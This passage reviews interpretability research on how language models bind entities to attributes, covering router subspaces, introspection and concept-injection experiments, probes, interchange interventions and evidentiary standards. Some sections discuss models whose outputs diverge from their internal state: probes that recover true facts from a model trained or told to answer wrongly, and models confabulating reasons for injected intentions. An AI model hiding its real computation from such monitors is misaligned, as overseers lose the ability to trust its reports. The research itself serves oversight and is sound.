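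| Subspace learned from | Model | Reported colour changes | Person changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour answers | Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 0% |
| person answers | Qwen2.5-3B | 32% | 100% |
| colour answers | Falcon3-3B | 100% | 49% |
| person answers | Falcon3-3B | 29% | 100% |

An edit can change the colour Qwen reports without changing the person it assigns the object to. The separation is much weaker in Falcon3, where changing the colour also changed the person about half the time. Pythia could not apply the rule at all. Steele and colleagues relate the result to evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer. On their account, an edit could change what the model writes without changing the information it uses.

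A simpler explanation is that the model had already applied the rule. In Qwen, the edit was at layer 34 of 36, so the activation may already have contained both the colour and the person. Changing the colour that late would not change the person. In Falcon3, the edit was at layer 13 of 22, which left more layers to apply the rule to the new colour, so we would expect the person to change more often, and it did.

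Repeating the experiment at earlier layers would help decide between these explanations. If the colour and the person were still separable before the model had applied the rule, the model would have to be using two versions of the same value. The experiment also covers only one rule, with one training run per subspace.

### Routers and lookbacks

The router resembles the pointer in Prakash and colleagues' lookback account, where a question about a character and a container directs attention to a matching address at the right drink. But in that account the address includes the character, and nothing marks the context as a belief. Actual values are not tied to a character, so a lookback for "In fact the cup is" would need a different kind of address.

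Steele and colleagues suggest that lookbacks and routers are parts of the same process. A lookback would compute a character's belief from what the character saw and write that belief into the value slot. The router might then be the pointer that retrieves it. To establish this, they would have to edit the queries and keys inside attention heads, which match pointers to addresses. So far they have edited only the residual stream.

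If the router is a pointer, there must be an address for it to match. The information about belief and reality that the probe found at the colour word is an obvious candidate. The model would store blue the same way in every context and keep a separate mark beside it, which it would use to find the right colour when answering the question. This would combine the two answers to the original question and closely resemble binding IDs, with a context in place of a person or a box.

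All the evidence for routers comes from one research group, and the two papers rely on each other for parts of the argument. For example, the paper on many contexts relies on the belief paper for most of its evidence that slot and router are separate. An independent group could start by applying the colour-mismatch control to transfers between different kinds of context.

### Surface cues in hypothetical texts

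Older evidence suggested that most language models relied largely on surface cues, such as individual words, to complete hypothetical texts. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models texts that begin "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them." Some continue with "Families would feed cats with", where the right word is "cabbages" rather than "fish". Others continue with "In reality, families feed cats with", where it is "fish". A model that only reacts to the word "vegetarians" would prefer "cabbages" in both. The table shows how often each model preferred the hypothetical answer in a large set of such texts:

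| Model | After "would feed" | After "In reality" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71% | 28% |
| MPNet | 67% | 58% |
| RoBERTa | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-2 | 54% | 52% |
| BERT | 34% | 39% |

Only GPT-3 clearly changed its preference, and in a smaller set of hand-written texts that preference fell only from 69% to 56%. Li and colleagues also replaced the cats with unspecified pets, so knowledge about cats could not help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so the sentence "In fact, people feed the pets with" should end with "fish". GPT-3 preferred "fish" 48% of the time in this case, compared with 32% after "Because the pets are vegetarians", where "fish" is wrong, and 74% with no introduction. The word "vegetarians" therefore made GPT-3 more likely to prefer "cabbages" in both cases, though less so after "if".

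Language models have become much better since then. Steele and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, Llama-70B and models from the Claude and Gemini families made no errors when eight objects each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. They also argue that their controls rule out surface cues as an explanation. For example, the router for paintings still worked at least 98% of the time when the text used "shows", "depicts" or "according to", so it doesn't depend on one fixed phrase.

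However, the two tasks differ in what the text provides. In most of Steele and colleagues' texts, each colour is in the same sentence as the words that introduce its context, so the model only has to find the right sentence. The text about vegetarian cats doesn't state what they would eat, so the model has to work that out from the hypothetical and keep the result separate from what it has learned about real cats. The newer experiments come closest to this in texts where a condition determines which of several colours applies. In those texts, a subspace learned from stated hypothetical colours kept only a third of its effect in Qwen2.5-14B. The router could therefore be good at retrieving hypothetical values that the text supplies but play little part in working out what would follow from them.

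## Whether a model can hold content that its input does not state

People can imagine a colour that no text mentions, even while they read about something else. For a model to do the same, its activations at one piece of text would have to contain information about something that the text doesn't mention.

Content can go beyond the input to different degrees. If we tell a model to think about aquariums while it copies a sentence about a painting, the word "aquariums" is in the prompt, though not in the sentence. If we tell it to think about citrus fruits, it has to come up with "orange" itself. Experimenters can also add a concept directly to the activations, in which case nothing in the input corresponds to it.

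### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, all since superseded. The prompt told the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Another version told it not to think about the word. To get a vector for the word, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey measured the strength of the thought as the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at the tokens of the copied sentence, using vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline.

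All nine models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it less strongly, though most were still above baseline. The difference between the two instructions was typically larger in the older models. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation had faded to baseline by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the output, while in the Claude 3 models it was still present there. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

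Sentences like "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced little or no difference, so negation alone does not explain the result. But both sentences mention aquariums, so comparing them does not show how much of the signal comes from the mention itself.

### Content that the model works out silently

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for held content with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction at each layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. It does this by averaging, over a thousand texts, how small changes to the activation at layer *l* affect the final activations at the same and later tokens:

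*J*<sub>l</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>l</sub>.

Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>l</sub>, and then by the matrix the model uses to score its next token, gives a ranked list of words that the activation inclines the model to say.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word in a range of layers was "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number was in the prompt or the output. In the last few layers, the lens showed the rest of "crookedly".

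The target almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, and most often when the model was told to think about it. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people told to suppress a thought have it more often than people told nothing. However, they also found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it up almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Compared with a bare mention, "ignore" therefore seems to work partially, and "don't think about" works less well. The trace that Lindsey found may also come from the mention of the word rather than from any effort to suppress it.

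### Telling an injected concept from the text

To test whether a model confuses held content with the text it is reading, Lindsey added the vector for a word such as "bread" to the activations at every token of an unrelated sentence. Lindsey then asked the model, in separate prompts, to name the word it was thinking about and to repeat the sentence. A judge model matched the first answer to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and the repeated sentence had to be exactly right. All the models did well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. But success depended on the prompt's wording, and the Opus models did much worse when it left out "Answer immediately".

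The model could do this without marking the concept as a thought. The injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers, and the model may copy a sentence using information from earlier layers, which the injection leaves unchanged.

In a harder test, the experimenters tell the model that they may have injected a thought and ask whether it detects one. To succeed, the model has to say yes before it mentions the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and none of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. The other models did worse, and the more capable ones among them were not reliably better. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

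The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain its successes. When it was asked just whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without the explanation, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

Models can also treat an injected concept as their own intention. Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer "bread" on its behalf. When asked about the word afterwards, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" at the sentence's tokens, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge what it intended,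 but it can't always distinguish injected content from its own.

### Using unstated content

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether unstated content affects answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" in its middle layers and answered "8". When they swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

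They use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a small number of lens directions can reproduce. It never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance in an activation, so most of the information about a concept could be outside it. They split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped each part separately to compare their effects. In one task, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The other task used two-step questions like the one about the spider.

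| Part exchanged | New item among top five answers | New answer to two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| lens directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| remainder | 5% | 28% |
| remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The result in the first column is partly true by construction, since the lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. The second column is more informative because the model never outputs "spider".

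Not every use of a concept goes through the J-space. After a model read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. Their results, which come from Claude models, don't depend on this comparison. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the results on a model with public weights.

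### Planned rhymes

In the fruit experiment, the model held content that it did not need, while in the spider experiment it used the content at once. A planned rhyme would require both holding and using content, because the model would have to hold the rhyme while writing the rest of the line before using it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for such plans in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", a model might continue with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Linear probes predicted the second line's final word better from the activation at the line break than from the activation at the second line's first word, and this advantage grew with model size in all three families.

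Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a text whose first line called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the continuations switched to the new rhyme, and five attention heads carried most of the effect. The same replacement had little or no effect in the other 13 models. In most of those, replacing the activation at "fright" changed the rhyme, so they apparently retrieve the rhyme from that word when they generate the rhyming word.

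Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may hold only the sound "-ight", which the input supplies, rather than a planned word. An example from Gurnee and colleagues avoids this problem. When they swapped the lens directions for "fight" and "light" in Sonnet 4.5, a line that would have ended in "coming fight" ended in "morning light" instead. The rhyme sound stayed the same, so the edit must have changed the planned word. It also changed the word before it.

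### Continuations that the model did not choose

A model choosing between two actions might also represent where the rejected one leads. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested this in Gemma-4-31B with small mazes described in text. Each maze has two starting actions, and each action leads through a chain of arbitrarily labeled states to a reward. Just before the model answered, a probe read its activation and had to pick, from six candidates, the second state on the path the model was about to reject. The probe had to be right for both of two versions of the maze that differed in the rejected path.

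Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs of mazes. The probe was right for 2.0% of them, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 19.5%.

This result is only weak evidence that the model did not represent the rejected path, because the probe would probably have failed either way. The probe compared the activation with vectors for the labels taken out of context, and later checks showed that it could not reliably identify even labels that the prompt stated outright.

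Sion then took the label vectors from where the labels occur in the prompt. Accuracy rose to about 0.69, but this may have come from elimination. Only two states were possible at that depth, and a control that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other one scored 0.82. In a final design, the rejected path split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Swapping them changed the right answer but left both label vectors unchanged, so only the activation before the answer could reveal the difference.

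| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| first state on the chosen path, from 12 candidates | 0.886 |
| continuation of the chosen path | 0.756 |
| continuation of the rejected path, label vectors identical | 0.521 |
| continuation of the rejected path, label vectors free to differ | 0.703 |

The 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557) is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This result is more informative than the original failure because the same kind of probe could read the chosen path. If the activation before the answer had represented both paths equally clearly and in the same form, the probe should have found the rejected one too. The model could still represent the rejected path more weakly, in a different format or at other tokens. The last row suggests that some of the information is at the labels, where the probe could combine it with the activation before the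 answer. Sion treats these follow-up results as exploratory.

The task may also not have required the model to represent the continuation. The model has to compute which action earns more, but not which of two labels lies on the way to the smaller reward. A task whose answer depends on the rejected path's states would be a fairer test.

### Single concepts and bound structure

None of these experiments shows a model imagining a red square beside a blue circle. Lindsey's vectors each stand for one word, and the standard lens gives a list of single tokens. That list would name the colours and shapes in an imagined scene without showing which colour belongs to which shape.

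The lens's lists don't even show which items the model has read. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a long list of animals, nearly all of them appeared in the lens after the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet read. With unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared at a time, and one or two in any single layer. The model could hold two concepts at the same token when told to, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding another concept. These results show limits on how many concepts the model can hold at once, but they don't show whether it can join two of them.

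Around 25 lens directions are typically active at once. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that several of them may be facets of a single object or scene. If so, the model has to record which facets belong together. That record could well be outside the J-space, where Gurnee and colleagues mostly found features for syntax and bookkeeping. Binding tags would fit that description. Sion's mazes come closer to testing binding, because the probe had to read which state follows which action. But the prompt states each of those links, and the probe succeeded most clearly on the path the model chose.

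A direct test could tell a model to imagine a square the colour of blood beside a circle the colour of a clear sky while it copies an unrelated sentence. The lens should show "red" and "blue", which the prompt doesn't contain, and a probe trained on both pairings could test whether the activations distinguish them. The model would then name the square's colour with attention from the question to the instruction blocked, so that the answer had to come from what it held while copying. Substituting the activations from a run with the colours swapped should change the answer to "blue".

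## What probes and interventions can establish about binding

A probe that distinguishes a scene with a red square and a blue circle from one with a red circle and a blue square may be computing the pairing itself rather than reading it from the network. Suppose each picture has one object on each side, and a network encodes only the left object's colour (*c* = 1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape (*s* = 1 for square, −1 for circle). The right object always has the other colour and the other shape, so these two numbers determine the whole scene.

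| Left object | Right object | *c* | *s* | *c* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle | red square | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| red circle | blue square | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| blue square | red circle | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe computes the score *w*<sub>1</sub>*c* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s* + *b*, where *c* represents colour and *s* represents shape. The average score is *b* for the two pictures of each scene, so the probe can't score both pictures of the first scene above both pictures of the second. A quadratic probe can separate the scenes perfectly by multiplying *c* by *s*, but the probe is then combining colour with shape, which the network never did.

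An attention probe that receives one vector for each side of the picture can do even more of the binding itself, by finding the side that contains red and reading the shape there.

If a network adds up the four features, no probe can recover which ones were paired, because the sum doesn't contain that information. A flexible probe is therefore a good test of whether a vector still contains the pairing. We can learn more about how the pairing is encoded from a restricted probe, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison of linear and quadratic probes on DINOv2.

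### Controls for flexible probes

Flexible probes can also memorise their training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this with control tasks, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A control task for binding could randomly assign one of two labels to each combination of colour and shape. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, a high score on the real ones is only weak evidence that the network represents binding.

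The probe can also be tested on combinations left out of its training. A probe that memorised "red square" as a unit can't recognise a blue square it has never seen. But a probe that learned to multiply colour by shape can recognise new combinations, so this test rules out memorisation but not multiplication by the probe. Running the same probe on an untrained network, as Uselis and colleagues did with CLIP, shows how much of the score comes from the input and the probe.

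The score also has to beat what a probe could achieve by knowing which values appear in the text but not which object has which value. In one test from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, each text uses six of 25 possible values, so this baseline is 17%, compared with 4% for a random guess among all 25. Tang and colleagues point out a similar problem with yes-or-no probes for objects in boxes. If seven boxes hold three objects each, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right about 86% of the time.

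Where a probe succeeds can also help distinguish mechanisms. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares circuits that match positions with circuits that transfer an attribute, such as colour. Only in the second kind should the colour become much easier to decode at the object's token. This increase was much larger in vision-language models than in text-only models. The paper also blocked attention between tokens to find the paths that each circuit needs.

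### Readable before causal

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied when, during training, information that a probe can read starts to affect a model's answers. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe to read a target variable, then added a vector along the probe's direction to see whether the right answer became more likely.

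The probes were almost perfect in every model from training step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and step, the edit had no clear effect beyond that of random directions. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely, and it helped in only one. Xun concludes that representations become readable long before they become causal.

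This is limited evidence about binding, because the tasks only contrasted answer formats. A variable that a probe can read perfectly after so little training may also be detectable from the wording of the prompt, and the study had no untrained models for comparison. Both of Xun's preregistered tests of when the effect begins were inconclusive. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found an effect in the same direction, but it counted as weak under criteria set in advance.

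*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, also from September 2026, studied binding directly. When a Pythia model gave the wrong value for an entity, the researchers edited its activation at the end of the question. They added a vector half as long as the activation itself, whereas the vectors in Xun's main results had a length of 1. The table shows how many of Pythia-1.4B's errors each edit corrected:

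| Training step | Towards the right answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

By step 8,000, edits towards the right answer already worked well. Edits based on the probe may have lagged because the probe often chose the wrong target, but the saved data are not enough to confirm this. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, edits towards the right answer corrected 46% of errors at step 8,000 and 87% at the end, so wrong targets may not explain the whole lag in that model.

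Neither study shows that an edit changed a binding, since pushing the activation towards an answer may insert that answer directly. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* describes a better test, which changes one entity's value and checks whether the model's answers about the other entities stay the same.

*Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a preliminary blog post by Ransome, comes closer to testing binding. It uses Qwen3-14B and stories in which up to six people fill containers with drinks. Linear probes at the names identified each person's place in the order of mention with 98% accuracy. But swapping the activations' components along the probes' three main directions between two names changed none of the model's answers.

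Ransome then used a version of DAS to search for three directions that would change the answer when swapped. Swapping them made the model answer with the other person's drink in 86% of new prompts. The model therefore seems to use only some of the order information in the activation. However, the first swap covered only part of what the probes read.

### Why an unrestricted search can find any algorithm

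A search for interventions that change a network's answers may find one that relies on a mechanism the network never uses. DAS limits this risk by allowing only a rotation of the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when any invertible function can replace the rotation.

Their subject is causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. They proved that with unrestricted functions, any algorithm fits any network that meets five conditions:

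1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

For example, a network might answer questions about Alice and Bob from a memorised list of texts, without using any tags. Because every text has its own activation, a flexible enough function can identify the text from its activation and output the tag that the hypothesis predicts. The experimenter replaces this tag with one from another text, and the function converts the result into an activation that produces the predicted answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Every swap therefore succeeds, even though the network has no tags and the function does all the binding.

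Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions on real models. In one task, a sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The functions reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 100% even on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only once the model had finished training.

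The best reply is that a real mechanism should also work on new examples. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The function failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. Li and Webb guarded against this problem by testing their tag vectors on new entities.

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, though they can't formally justify this choice. It is awkward for binding because a network might store pairings as products, which a linear map could miss. A sufficiently flexible map, however, could appear to find a product code in a network that doesn't have one.

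### What the usual safeguards rule out

Even a linear subspace can be misleading. Suppose a network's answer about an object's colour doesn't normally depend on two particular neurons. The first is 1 for red and −1 for green, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a negative value would make the network answer "green". The two neurons' activations are then (1, 0) for a red object and (−1, 0) for a green one.

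Copying the green object's component along the direction (1, 1) into the red object's activation gives (0, −1), which changes the answer to "green" even though neither neuron normally contributes to the answer. Makelov and colleagues called this kind of result an interpretability illusion in 2024, and other researchers have disputed their argument.

Removing the subspace on normal inputs won't necessarily expose the problem. Removing the component along (1, 1) from the red object's activation leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also pushes the answer towards "green". Setting both neurons to their average of 0 would leave the answer unchanged, which would show that the network can answer without them. Ablation is therefore more informative when it also covers the space around the learned directions.

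Ablation can also mislead because later components sometimes compensate for the one removed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this to experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds' song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The immediate effect partly reflects disruption to other regions, so it doesn't show what the silenced region does.

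Editing random subspaces gives a baseline for the effect of an edit, and this baseline can be high, as with the 58% in Steele and colleagues' experiments on paintings. But exceeding it is an easy test for a subspace that was selected through training for its effect. Repeating the same search for a subspace on an untrained network would be a harder test.

Subspaces found without using the model's answers avoid this problem. For example, Dai and colleagues fitted their grid to the order of entities and relations, and only then tested whether it affected the answers. It is also strong evidence if a subspace transfers to a task that wasn't used to find it, though this doesn't identify what the two tasks have in common.

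### Propositional probes

If tags record what a model has read, they should help us recover that information. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested this on Tulu-2-13b in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their probes turn activations into statements such as "Carol lives in Italy".

One linear probe per category first finds the names, countries, occupations and foods in a text. A binding measure then compares each attribute's activation with each name's and assigns the attribute to the name with the highest score. To find this measure, the researchers looked for changes to the activations that make the model treat a name and an attribute as a pair:

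1. They took a text about two people and moved the tags of both names to their midpoint, then did the same for the attributes. The model could now only guess who lived where.
2. They shifted the two names' activations by *x* and −*x*, and the two attributes' activations by *y* and −*y*.
3. They measured *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability of the right answer.

For small shifts, *F* is roughly 0.5 + *x*<sup>T</sup>*Hy*. Shifting only the names or only the attributes leaves it at 0.5, and it rises when the two shifts match. The matrix *H* is the second derivative of *F* with respect to *x* and *y*, and the 50 strongest of its 5,120 directions were enough to swap tags. If *U* contains these directions and *S* their strengths, the score for activations *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> is

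*h*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*US*²*U*<sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>2</sub>.

This measure is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each activation when the other stays fixed.

The researchers computed *H* from texts about two people, but swaps in its subspace also worked between the second and third of three people. DAS also learned a subspace from texts about two people, but swaps in that subspace worked between the first two people and not between the second and third, so DAS had fitted the swap it was trained on without capturing tags in general.

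Feng and colleagues then compared using the probes with asking the model directly. Each text contained six facts about two people. In the table, "overlap" is the number of facts that appear in both the true list and the recovered list, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Text | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple sentences | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
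| short stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| stories in Spanish | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| simple sentences, with "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| short stories, with the same instruction | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

The paper compares these scores with a random guess, which would score almost zero. But a list with the right attributes and randomly assigned owners would typically contain three true facts and three false ones, which gives an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. With the DAS or random subspaces in place of *H*, the probes scored 0.33 to 0.35 on simple sentences, so they identified the attributes but matched them to owners only about as well as chance.

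The probes' outputs hardly changed when the prompt told the model to give the opposite answer. This isn't very surprising, since a model needs the facts to give their opposites. The model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish is a better test, and the probes still recovered many facts that it answered wrongly about. In texts that contradict gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects both how the model binds people to their properties and how it answers questions about them.

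The method can't yet handle ordinary text. It works with fixed lists of possible values, and in texts about three people the binding measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. It also infers the relation from the type of attribute, so it couldn't distinguish the country where someone lives from the country where they were born. Dai and colleagues' grid addresses this last problem with a separate index for the relation.

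Probes can still miss changes to a box's contents. If models mark a removed object with a separate tag, as Tang and colleagues found, a probe that only matches the original tags would still place the object in its old box. The probes in the Pythia study also helped to correct the model. When the two gave different answers, shifting the model's activations towards the probe's answer raised the finished Pythia-1.4B's accuracy across all questions from 32% to 75%. At training step 8,000, the same procedure lowered accuracy slightly, from 26% to 24%.

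### The standard of evidence

Hu and colleagues propose a general standard for claims about mechanisms. Showing that a network uses some information is only an early step, because the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Researchers should state what operation they think the component performs, then predict which quantities an edit will change and which it will leave unchanged. They should also work out how the components depend on each other and test whether the account holds under other conditions.

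By this standard, if swapping two tags changes the model's output to the other person's country, that is good evidence that the tags matter. Showing that they work as addresses requires a more specific prediction, like the one Prakash and colleagues made about exchanging pointers and addresses together. The same account can hold in another model whose attention heads are in different places, since networks can carry out one algorithm with different components.

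In the table, retrieval by attention has two rows because its strict version makes a different prediction from the lookback account.

| View | Observation that would count against it | Observation that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| matching tags | exchanging the tags at the tokens the model reads leaves the answers unchanged, or works only for the entities used to find the tags | a probe reads the order of mention |
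| products of vectors | in a vector that holds several objects, the product formula fails on role-filler pairs left out of the fit, although the network handles them correctly | a quadratic probe recovers the pairing |
| attention joins the pair only when a question comes | exchanging activations computed before the question changes which property the model assigns to an object | attention moves to the right word at the question |
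| attention matches a pointer with a stored address | changing both so that they match again does not restore the answer | changing either one alone disrupts the answer |
| unbound list of features | any probe that receives only the encoder's output can distinguish new scenes with the same features in different pairings | the model chooses the wrong caption |
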